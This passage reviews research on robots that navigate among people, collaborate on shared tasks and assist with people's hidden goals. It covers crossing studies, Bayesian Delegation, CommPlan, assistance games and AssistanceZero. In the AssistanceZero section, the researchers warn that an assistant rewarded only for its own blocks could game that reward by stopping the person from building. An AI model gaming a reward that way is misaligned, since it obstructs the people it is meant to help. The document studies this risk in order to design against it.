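People may not make way for a robot as they do for each other. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) had seven people walk across a gymnasium while a robot crossed their path at a right angle. The robot drove in a straight line at walking speed and never reacted to them. The researchers varied its starting time to change which of the two was on course to cross first.

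In 174 of the 243 trials, the person was on course to cross first, but in 70 of these they slowed down or turned to let the robot go ahead. They mostly did this when they would have passed less than about 80 centimetres in front of it. When the robot was on course to cross first, nobody went ahead of it. In earlier experiments with two people, the order of crossing was almost always settled well before they met. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that participants gave way to the robot because they didn't know how it would behave, had little experience of robots, or were afraid of being hurt by a heavy metal object.

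Seven people is a small sample, and the researchers had told them that an obstacle might get in their way, which may have made them more cautious. If the pattern holds more widely, a robot that learned from recordings of people walking among people would underestimate how often they give way to it, while one that learned from its own encounters would find that it can usually go first. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports that the people observed around delivery robots were already giving way consistently. Better prediction could make this imbalance worse unless the robot's reward includes a penalty for making people wait. Lo, Alkoby and Stone use a single weight to balance the robot's progress against other people's. Their simulated robot always waited for the pedestrian when most of the weight was on other people's progress, and pushed ahead when most of it was on its own.

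Averages also hide large differences between people. Lo, Alkoby and Stone put a robot in a public space and programmed it to slow down only when a collision was imminent. Some pedestrians cooperated with it. Others always gave way, and some of these said they couldn't predict what it would do. A third group walked close in front of it, and some of them complained that it should have waited.

### Planning for the worst at the last moment

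A robot can protect itself against uncooperative people by assuming that everyone will do whatever is worst for its plan, but it will then be slow for the same reason that it freezes. The planner by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues makes this assumption only at the point where a collision could happen. They model a crossing as a stochastic game that ends in a game of Chicken, in which the worst outcome is for both to go, as at the supply room door. If $T$ is the last moment at which the two could collide, the robot chooses its actions to maximize

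$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] + \min_{a_H} Q_T(s_T, a_R, a_H)$$

Before $T$, the robot averages over what people are likely to do, but at $T$ it considers the worst they could do. In practice, it searches action sequences about four seconds ahead and discards any sequence in which a person could cause a collision by changing speed within a set limit.

Lo, Fernandez and colleagues tested the planner in simulation against the three types of pedestrian. The planner always predicted cooperative behaviour, so it was often wrong. It had to drop to a safe speed in 74% of trials when crossing paths with one aggressive pedestrian, compared with 21% for a cooperative one. They also compared three planners over 20 trials in a harder test with four agents and a random mixture of types.

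| Planner | Average delay | Trials in which the first plan already included slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the worst throughout | 4.95 s | 100% |
| Assumes cooperation, with a collision check while moving | 3.35 s | 30% |
| Assumes the worst only at the critical moment | 3.22 s | 85% |

All three planners had to slow down in every trial, and none had a collision. Without a safety check, a planner that assumed cooperation collided in 70% of trials. The new planner was much faster than the one that always assumed the worst, but its lead of 0.13 seconds over the third planner is too small to mean much. Its main advantage was that it usually predicted from the start that it would have to slow down, so it braked without warning in 15% of trials instead of 70%.

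The absence of collisions is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner discarded plans that could lead to one. A collision meant coming within 80 centimetres of someone at more than 0.3 metres per second. Lo, Alkoby and Stone, whose planner uses the same approach, say its safety depends on knowing the limits of what people might do and could be confirmed only by tests among real people. Sun and Murphey's 2025 method of learning how people adjust to one another also needs such tests.

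### Showing who goes first

A robot can also make the order of crossing clear. The planner in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) predicts how a person will react to each movement the robot might make. To let the person go first, the robot slows down early, because the planner predicts that the person will take this as an invitation. The robot can also send a signal to a vibrating device that the person wears. Because the planner applies a small penalty for signalling, the robot signals mainly when the order is unclear.

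Twelve people crossed the robot's path at a right angle. When the robot communicated both by moving and by sending signals through a device they wore, they walked in front of it in 92% of the trials in which it meant to let them go first, and in 9% of those in which it meant to go first. When it communicated only by moving, they walked in front of it in about half of the trials in which it meant to go first. With both kinds of communication, people also took shorter paths than with a robot that avoided collisions without predicting their movements, and they trusted the robot most. The robot that communicated only by moving predicted people in the same way, so the signals probably account for the extra trust and for the clearer order of crossing when the robot meant to go first. Few people in a hospital would be wearing the device, so a light or a sound would have to replace it.

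### Separate tasks at one table

Avoidance also matters when a person and a robot arm work side by side. Pellegrinelli and colleagues set up a gift-wrapping task with four boxes. The person tied a ribbon round each box and the robot stamped it, in any order. They would get in each other's way if they worked on the same box at the same time, so the robot had to reach any box that the person was not about to use.

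To infer which box that was, the robot compared the path of the person's hand with the most direct path to each box. If $C$ is the length of the path so far, $C_g$ the shortest distance left to box $g$, and $D_g$ the direct distance from the starting point, then

$$P(\text{path} \mid g) \approx \exp(-(C + C_g - D_g))$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the size of the detour. Suppose the hand's movement is a detour of 2 centimetres if the person wants the first box and 12 centimetres if they want the second. If 10 centimetres counts as one unit of cost and both boxes were equally likely before, the first now has a probability of 0.73. The robot used hindsight optimisation to choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the boxes the person might want, so it did not have to settle on one box. It updated this choice as the hand moved.

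Pellegrinelli and colleagues compared this robot with one that committed to a box once it was 50% sure of the person's goal, and another that stamped the boxes in a random order fixed beforehand. Twenty-eight people worked with all three robots, and the researchers excluded two participants for not following instructions.

| Robot | Trials with a collision | Robot's average working time | Average time for the whole task |
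|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12 of 26 | 46.4 s | 58.6 s |
| Predicts, then commits | 8 of 26 | 56.7 s | 60.6 s |
| Keeps updating | 0 of 26 | 64.6 s | 65.9 s |

People waited an average of 0.46 seconds for the robot that kept updating, compared with 1.62 seconds for the robot with a fixed order. The updating robot did worse on its own task, as one would expect from a robot that avoids people. Its slower movements may also have prevented some collisions, which the study cannot rule out because it did not test a slow robot with a fixed order. People gave lower ratings after a collision, but otherwise they did not prefer any of the three robots.

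That robot assumed the person's movements did not depend on its own. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*. In their simulation, two arms each had to move their own block across a shared surface. The robot considered eight plans for each arm, including staying still, and simulated all 64 combinations. It scored each combination separately for each arm by the time that arm took, counting a collision as infinite time. This is co-activity by the definitions used earlier, since the robot's own score did not include the time the person spent waiting.

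There were often several Nash equilibria, some with the robot going first and others with the person going first. The robot chose between them using a social norm and an estimate of whether this person tended to insist or yield. Under the norm, the arm with the shorter clear path goes first. With simulated partners, the robot had fewer safety stops than a selfish robot or one that used only the norm, and took about as long as they did. A defensive robot that waited for its partner had the fewest stops but was the slowest.

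The result was different with six real people, who controlled their arm with a gamepad. The robot that adapted to its partner had the most safety stops, while the selfish and defensive robots had few. Bansal and colleagues found that stops with those two robots became rarer over repeated trials, probably because people learned what to expect and kept clear. Stops with the adaptive robot increased at first and then levelled off. People may have found it hard to adjust to a robot that was adjusting to them. But the robot could also act faster than they could, which made it easy for them to choose to wait, and there were too few participants for a significance test.

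## Collaborating on a shared task

In parallel play, each arm had its own block to move, so the partners only had to keep out of each other's way. Moving a bed is different because neither the nurse nor the robot can do it alone. A collaborative task needs a reward that both parties share and know, and actions from both of them must affect it. If the robot could push the bed without help, it would only need the nurse to stand clear.

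The robot can't see the nurse's plan, such as which end they will take or whether they want to clear a trolley out of the way first. It updates its belief as before, but over the person's plan or current subtask instead of their goal.

### Planning for both

The simplest method ignores this uncertainty and plans as if the robot controlled the nurse's body as well as its own. In Dragan's perfect collaboration model, the robot looks for the pair of action sequences with the highest total reward:

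$$(\mathbf{u}_R^*, \mathbf{u}_H^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R,\, \mathbf{u}_H} R(s_0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

The robot then takes the first step of its part and expects the person to take the first step of theirs. People soon depart from this plan because nobody has told them about it. They may also make mistakes, care about something the reward leaves out, or not realise that the robot shares their aim. When this happens, the robot plans again for both of them from the new situation.

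A robot can finish a shared task sooner if it recognises early which part the person is doing. Suppose a nurse and a robot have to collect two trolleys, one at each end of a 20-metre corridor. They start in the middle and both move at 1 metre per second, so the job takes 10 seconds if they go in opposite directions. The robot goes left, but so does the nurse. If the robot changes its plan only when the nurse reaches the trolley, it has to travel the whole corridor to the other one, and the job takes 30 seconds. If it recognises where the nurse is going after 2 seconds and turns back, the job takes 14.

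*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this online with a two-player version of the travelling-salesman problem, the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of places. Participants clicked on a task to send their avatar to it, while a robot avatar chose its own tasks. Either partner could do some tasks alone, but others needed both at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. Each of the 15 layouts had five or six tasks.

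Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its first plan unless the person made that plan impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot received their destination as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it had to infer the destination from the avatar's movement, using the noisily rational model. The avatar moved along a curve so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong, which it did 27% of the time on average.

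Liu and colleagues recruited 234 people and analysed the results of 196, having excluded most of the others for failing attention checks.

| Comparison | Time saved per layout | Difference in ratings on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive robot against fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive robot that inferred the task, against reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive robot that knew the task, against reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

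In their final rankings, people preferred the predictive robot to the reactive one and the reactive one to the fixed one. Their preference for the predictive robot also grew during the experiment.

The savings are small, and their exact size means little. The timing excluded the time people spent choosing a task, and the researchers had picked layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform very differently, though not always in the predictive robot's favour. The fact that people noticed the difference is more telling. They may have noticed partly because the robot less often headed for the task they had chosen. The person and the robot competed for the same task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 8.6% with the robot that inferred the person's task and 1.5% with the robot that knew it.

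The robot's wrong guesses did surprisingly little harm. It could correct them as the avatar's path straightened out, and even if it went to the wrong task, it might still do something useful there. That would be less helpful to someone who needed the robot to lift the other end of a bed. Liu and colleagues also point out that people don't always want a robot to adapt to them in this way. In factories where a schedule assigns jobs in advance, people have preferred a robot that gives them instructions.

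### Joining in or taking another job

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the layout showed which tasks needed two partners. In a kitchen or on a ward, the robot often has to decide whether to help with what the person is doing or work on something else. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) developed a method for making this decision, called Bayesian Delegation, and tested it in simulated kitchens based on Overcooked.

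Each cook keeps a belief about who is doing what. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four possibilities, because the cooks can split the subtasks in two ways or work together on either one. If $z$ is one of these allocations and $z_i$ is the subtask it gives to cook $i$, the update after both cooks act is

$$b'(z) \propto b(z) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s, z_i)$$

where each $P$ comes from the noisily rational formula. The starting probabilities favour allocations that the cooks can complete quickly and rule out subtasks that they can't begin yet. Each cook then acts on the most probable allocation. If it puts both cooks on the same subtask, the cook plans for the two of them together, as in Dragan's model, and carries out its own part. Otherwise it predicts the other cook's movements and plans around them.

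Suppose a robot and a person are making a salad, and someone has to chop a tomato and a lettuce. The robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for each way of splitting the jobs and 0.2 for each way of sharing one. Before the robot has moved, the person takes a step towards the lettuce, which they would do with probability 0.7 if they meant to chop the lettuce and 0.1 if they meant to chop the tomato. The probability that the person is chopping the lettuce and the robot should chop the tomato rises to 0.53, and the probability that both should work on the lettuce rises to 0.35, so the robot goes for the tomato.

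If a counter divides the kitchen so that only the robot can reach the vegetables and only the person can reach the knife, neither can chop anything alone. The robot therefore rules out the two split allocations and passes a vegetable across the counter, without anyone having to program this as a special case.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps the cooks needed, with a limit of 100.

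| Type of cook | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with a different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting probabilities, never updates them | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Starts with equal probabilities, then updates | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Takes whichever subtask it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

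For two cooks of the same type, good starting probabilities helped more than watching the partner did. Watching mattered most when they made a salad in a divided kitchen. They could combine the ingredients in three orders, and neither could finish alone, so they had to settle on one. Cooks that never updated their beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, with neither putting anything down for the other.

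The method doesn't let a cook detect when it has finished its part of a shared subtask. After passing the last ingredient across the counter, the cook should start the next subtask, but it still treats itself as busy with the previous one.

Wu and colleagues also asked 60 people to watch short scenes and judge what each cook was doing. In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter, either to pass it on for plating or to free their hands for the lettuce. The next few steps make passing it on the more likely explanation. Across all the scenes, Bayesian Delegation matched people's judgements better than the four simpler methods, although the researchers had chosen $\beta$ to improve the match. This is evidence about how people interpret cooks, not how people cook, and no person worked alongside the agents.

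### Unfamiliar partners

A hospital robot will often work with someone it has never met, so the last column of that table is the most relevant to it. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same study, lists the result for every pairing. Its results show that one flexible cook can make up for some of its partner's rigidity. Two cooks that each took their own quickest subtask needed 71.1 steps, but the pair needed only 58.9 when one of them used Bayesian Delegation instead.

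However, Bayesian Delegation was only half a step better with unfamiliar partners than the version that started with equal probabilities, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The partners were also only somewhat unfamiliar, because all five types worked from the same list of subtasks. A person may divide up the job differently.

Much of the recent work on unfamiliar partners instead has an agent practise in simulation with many kinds of partner until it can cope with a new one, as the agents trained by state blocking did in 2026. Wu and colleagues' cooking agents don't need this practice, but somebody has to write out the subtasks for every recipe. Their comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the agents they tried to train on whole recipes never succeeded with the computing power available.

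These kitchens also leave out much of what people do when they cook together. Wu and colleagues' cooks moved in fixed time steps and couldn't talk. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) describes a test environment, Cooperative Cuisine, where people and agents can act at any moment, talk to each other and face time pressure. Partners have to divide the work as they go. A good score there would be stronger evidence that an agent could work with a stranger on a ward.

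### Deciding when to speak

A robot that can talk could ask the nurse which end of the bed they want, but every question interrupts the nurse, so a robot that asked before each movement would be exhausting to work with. In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) treat speaking as one more action in the robot's POMDP, with a penalty. Their system, CommPlan, lets the robot say where it is going, ask where the person is going, or ask the person to use a particular workstation.

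In their version, a message costs 1 point if the robot has been quiet for at least three seconds. If it last spoke $t$ seconds ago, and $t$ is less than 3, the cost is

$$15^{\,1 - t/3}$$

so speaking again immediately costs 15 points, and speaking again after one second costs about 6.

Suppose the person will go to one of two workstations, the robot is 70% sure which, and the team loses 8 points if both go to the same one. If the robot says nothing and goes to the one that is probably free, the team loses 2.4 points on average. Unhelkar and colleagues assume that people answer a question 90% of the time and that the answer the robot hears is correct 90% of the time. Asking then cuts the expected loss from conflict to 0.96 points, or 1.96 with the 1-point penalty for asking, so the robot should ask. It should keep quiet if it spoke a second ago, or if it is already 80% sure where the person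 is going.

In the experiment, 15 people each made four sandwiches while a robot arm poured four cups of juice. The two could not use the same workstation at once. Unhelkar and colleagues learned how people move around the kitchen from 12 recordings of three people. The recordings included no talking, and the researchers specified by hand how people would respond to the robot's messages. They compared CommPlan with a silent robot and with one that followed fixed rules for speaking, such as asking whenever every destination had a probability below 35%.

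| Robot | Average team reward | Average time | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan achieved a significantly higher reward than either of the other two robots. The differences in time and in people's ratings were not statistically significant. Talking alone was not enough to improve performance, since the rule-following robot spoke almost as often as CommPlan but did no better than the silent one.

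It is less clear that CommPlan did better because of when it chose to speak, since it also planned its movements and messages together. The rule-following robot planned its movements as though it couldn't speak, so it could tell someone where it was going but couldn't choose a route on the expectation that they would make room. CommPlan also repeated itself at times, and Unhelkar and colleagues found that the costs became harder to set as they gave the robot more things to say. A model of how people choose what to pass on might help, and the editorial *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* (2025) describes one that covers communication under time pressure.

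Asking questions is more useful to a robot the less it can see. In *How to be Helpful?*, Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017) designed a furniture-assembly robot that could not see where the parts were or how far the person had got. It worked from an outline of the job that showed which steps had to follow one another and which could happen at the same time. For each step, it could bring or clear away an object, hold a part steady, or wait. While waiting, it could ask whether the person had finished or, if they probably had, move on without asking. The robot needed to know that the person would want the table leg held still, but not how to drive a screw.

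### A person who insists on a worse method

Two partners can agree that the bed has to go through the door but disagree about how. Suppose it goes through faster foot first, but the nurse keeps turning it head first. If the robot replans for both of them, each new plan has the nurse switching to foot first, because that is still the best they could do together. Liu and colleagues describe this as giving the person a new chance to act optimally, which helps if the person has made a slip. But if the nurse has made up their mind, the robot is wrong about the nurse at every step and keeps pulling the other way.

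The robot does better if it predicts the nurse's method and keeps a belief about how adaptable they are, as the table-carrying robot did. If going foot first would save 10 seconds and each disagreement wastes 4, trying once to persuade the nurse is worthwhile only if they are more than 40% likely to switch. Otherwise the robot should help turn the bed head first. It is still collaborating, because the shared reward is for moving the bed, and the slower method moves it sooner than continued disagreement would.

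The robot can also try to persuade the person without resisting their choice. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021) adds to the robot's POMDP the assumption that the person will infer the robot's target from its movements and may change their own target as a result. Earlier planners also modelled people as inferring a robot's intentions, but not as changing their own goals in response. A robot using the new model could move towards the foot of the bed early enough for the nurse to infer its target, and then follow the nurse's choice.

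All this assumes that the nurse's method is worse. The nurse may have a sore shoulder that makes turning the bed the other way painful. The robot's reward then leaves out something the nurse cares about, so the two rewards were never quite the same. The nurse may also know that a wheel at the foot end sticks, in which case their method is better even under the robot's reward.

### A partner who sees what the robot cannot

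The robots in the travelling-salesman, salad and sandwich studies could see everything about the task except their partner's intentions. A robot at one end of a bed also can't see past the other end. A Dec-POMDP can model this limited view, but the nurse would have to follow a policy prepared in advance.

*Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) offers a simpler approach for a partner who shares the robot's objective and sometimes suggests an action. The robot treats the suggestion as evidence about the world. The paper compares the robot to a pilot who is told to turn left when another aircraft is on the left. The pilot may conclude that something worse is ahead, such as high ground.

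The robot interprets a suggestion by working out what it would do itself in each possible state. One version of the method assumes that the partner suggests that action with probability $\tau$ and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the way ahead is clear, and the nurse says "left", which would be best only if something were blocking the way. With four possible actions and $\tau = 0.75$, the nurse would say "left" with probability 0.75 if the way were blocked and about 0.08 if it were clear. The suggestion therefore raises the probability of an obstacle from 0.1 to 0.5. With $\tau = 0.99$, it would rise to 0.97.

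A robot that simply obeyed would go left once and then try to go forward again, having learned nothing about the obstacle. In simulation, Asmar and Kochenderfer compared obeying suggestions with using them to update the robot's belief. In one test, the robot had to collect valuable rocks, but only its partner knew which ones were valuable. The robot scored 10.1 on average without help. It scored 16.9 when it obeyed every suggestion, but needed 8.4 suggestions that differed from its own plan. When it used suggestions to update its belief, it scored 16.4 with only 2.8 of them. The second method still beat working without help when more than half of the suggestions were random.

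The simulated partner was easier to interpret than a nurse would be. It used the same policy as the robot and differed mainly in what it could see, so the robot always got the right answer by asking what it would do itself. Asmar and Kochenderfer note that the method tolerates mistakes but not deliberate deception. It could also fail with a well-meaning nurse who says "left" because they always take the bed that way. The robot would mistake this preference for evidence of an obstacle. To distinguish them, its belief would have to cover the nurse's preferred way of moving the bed as well as the possible obstacles, or it would have to ask whether something was in the way.

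## Assisting with the person's own goal

A robot helping a nurse move a bed knows what counts as success, even if it can't tell how the nurse plans to move it. In the supply room, only the nurse knows what they came for. An assisting robot's reward is the nurse's reward, $r_R = r_H(\theta)$, so without knowing $\theta$ it can't tell whether a box of gloves is worth fetching.

In a shared task, the robot uses the nurse's behaviour to decide which part of the job to take. When it assists with the nurse's own goal, that behaviour is also its main evidence of what the goal is. A nurse who realises this may act differently, for example by pointing at a shelf they could easily reach themselves.

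### From hidden goals to assistance games

In Fern and colleagues' 2014 hidden-goal model, a person and an assistant take turns acting in the same environment. The assistant can see everything except the person's goal, which does not change. The person's policy depends on the goal, and the assistant tries to maximise the person's expected reward. For example, a robot might open doors for a nurse with a trolley, choosing each door according to where the nurse seems to be heading.

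Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this model treats the person as part of the environment. The nurse pushes the trolley as usual and never nods at a door to help the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a second player, in what researchers now call an assistance game. It has the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of a POMDP, with a set of actions for each player, and adds two things:

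- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ that both players share
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know

At the start, the person learns $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises

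$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\right]$$

The person's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the robot's can depend only on what it has seen. Because they share a reward, both gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, even though neither teaching nor learning is rewarded directly.

If the robot treats the person's policy as fixed, the game becomes a POMDP in which $\theta$ is the person's hidden type. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah and colleagues with showing this in 2020. The reward now depends on the hidden type too, so the robot has to average it over its belief:

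$$\bar r(s, a_R, b) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

Finding the best policies for both players at once is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person an action for every possible $\theta$. The coordinator has $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A_R|$ possible instructions at each step. If each player has five actions, there are 625 possible instructions with three goals and about 49 million with ten. According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), exact methods can therefore solve only very small games this way, and the solution is optimal only if the person always picks the best action. Practical assistants usually start from a fixed model of the person instead.

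### Useful under several goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

If the robot considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely, 90 paperclips are worth 45 on average, and so are 90 staples. Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, so the robot should make 50 of each. If it knew $\theta$, it would do this only when $\theta$ was between 0.44 and 0.56.

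The robot could improve on this by asking which item the person prefers. If the person answers truthfully, the preferred item is worth 0.75 on average, so 90 of them are worth 67.5. The question is worth asking if the trouble it causes the person is equivalent to losing less than 17.5 in reward. Learning the exact value of $\theta$ would raise the expected reward only to 67.8, so a more detailed question would hardly ever be worth the extra trouble.

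A question is also useless if every answer would lead to the same action. If the robot already knows that $\theta$ is below one third, it should make 90 staples, and learning whether $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.3 would not change that. Similarly, a robot that is unsure which dressing a nurse needs can start by clearing the trolley, which the nurse will need for either dressing. It has to ask only when it reaches the shelf, and by then the nurse may have made the answer obvious.

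### People who teach the robot

In the full version of the office example, the person goes first and makes two items while the robot watches. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples if they preferred staples even slightly. If the robot takes two staples as a sign to make 90 more, the total reward is $92(1-\theta)$. If the person makes one of each and the robot responds with 50 of each, the total is 51. One of each is better for anyone whose $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At $\theta = 0.49$, the person gives up 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

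Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. The robot learned a person's reward better when the person visited other good areas as well as the best one than when they took the efficient route straight to the best area and stayed there. However, the simulated people knew exactly how the robot learned, which few nurses would.

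In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) study a robot that expects people to teach it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

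Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone building the low shape would always do this, while someone building the tall shape could put either block first and so would do it half the time. The probability of the low shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person had started with the top block, the robot would have added one at the side. Either way the result is the tall shape, so someone who wants the low shape has no way to get it. This happens whenever the low shape's starting probability is below one third, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

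Lazarski and Fisac's method adds a round of reasoning about the person:

1. The robot works out what a person who ignored it would do for each goal.
2. It works out how a simple robot that expected such a person would respond, allowing for some random errors.
3. It works out what a person who foresaw that response would do.
4. It interprets the real person's action as if it came from the person in step 3.

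With a starting probability of 0.2 and a rationality coefficient of 1, the simple robot would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. Someone who wants the tall shape can expect to score 1.76 by starting with a top block and 1.32 by starting with a side block, so they should start with the top block. Someone who wants the low shape should start with a side block. The robot can now infer the person's goal from one action. If the person always chooses the better action, a side block shows for certain that they want the low shape.

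Real people are less consistent. A side block raises the probability of the low shape to only 0.71 if the person's $\beta$ is 5, and to 0.31 if it is 1. A probability of 0.31 is again too low to change what the robot does.

The method solves the whole game exactly if each goal has its own best signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The algorithm checks both conditions and reports when they fail. They would often fail in a supply room, where one reach towards a shelf could be for any of a dozen items. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on the computed block example, without human participants.

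Some researchers worry that a robot like this will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. In the block example, people who want the tall shape and ignore the robot will start at the side half the time. If 80% of people want the tall shape and nobody teaches, a robot that is certain of its interpretation builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the simple robot. The interpreting robot does better only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to what people do, so a person can get either shape, while the simple robot never builds the low one. Someone who wanted the tall shape but started at the side by chance could learn to start with the top block next time.

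A person and a robot that often work together could also gradually learn each other's signals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure the gap between the reward the pair earns and what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this problem.

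### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with over $10^{400}$ possible goals in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

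The assistant can often help without knowing much about the goal. For example, it can dig the foundation once the person has marked out the walls, but it needs to know exactly what the person wants before it can add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a simulated person using PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the simulated person did, so the reward was rarely a clear sign of which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could then gain reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself, which does not count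 as assisting under the reward test.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AssistanceZero's network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
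- a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The search uses the last two outputs to simulate what might follow each of the assistant's actions, sampling the person's moves and averaging the reward over the possible houses. Storing a separate probability for every house would be impossible, so the assistant stores ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the actions the search chose, the rewards that followed, the actual house and what the simulated person did. A version of the network without memory was no help at all. The search mattered only during training, as the finished assistant did just as well using the network's first output alone.

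The assistant's success also depends on the human model it practises with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two chose actions only to maximise reward. Three used behaviour cloning, based on 18 recorded games by five people, with an experienced player as assistant in half of the games. The last three combined the two approaches in a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those that are likely under a cloned model. The table shows both reward-based models and the best model of each other kind.

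| Human model | Error in predicting people who built alone | House completed alone after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The cloned model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind people in building. The combined model predicted actions nearly as well and built at about the same speed as people. The speeds match partly because Laidlaw and colleagues considered the speed of real builders when choosing how closely the search should follow the clone. A better reason to prefer the combined models is that assistants trained with them generally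 worked best with the other simulated people too, while those trained with the reward-based models did worst.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The "autocomplete" assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what the person would do next, and acted when it was confident. The "imitation" assistant had further training to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games.

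| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Cloned | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Cloned | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Cloned | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Combined | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Combined | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
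| Combined | Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Combined | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, sixteen people each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

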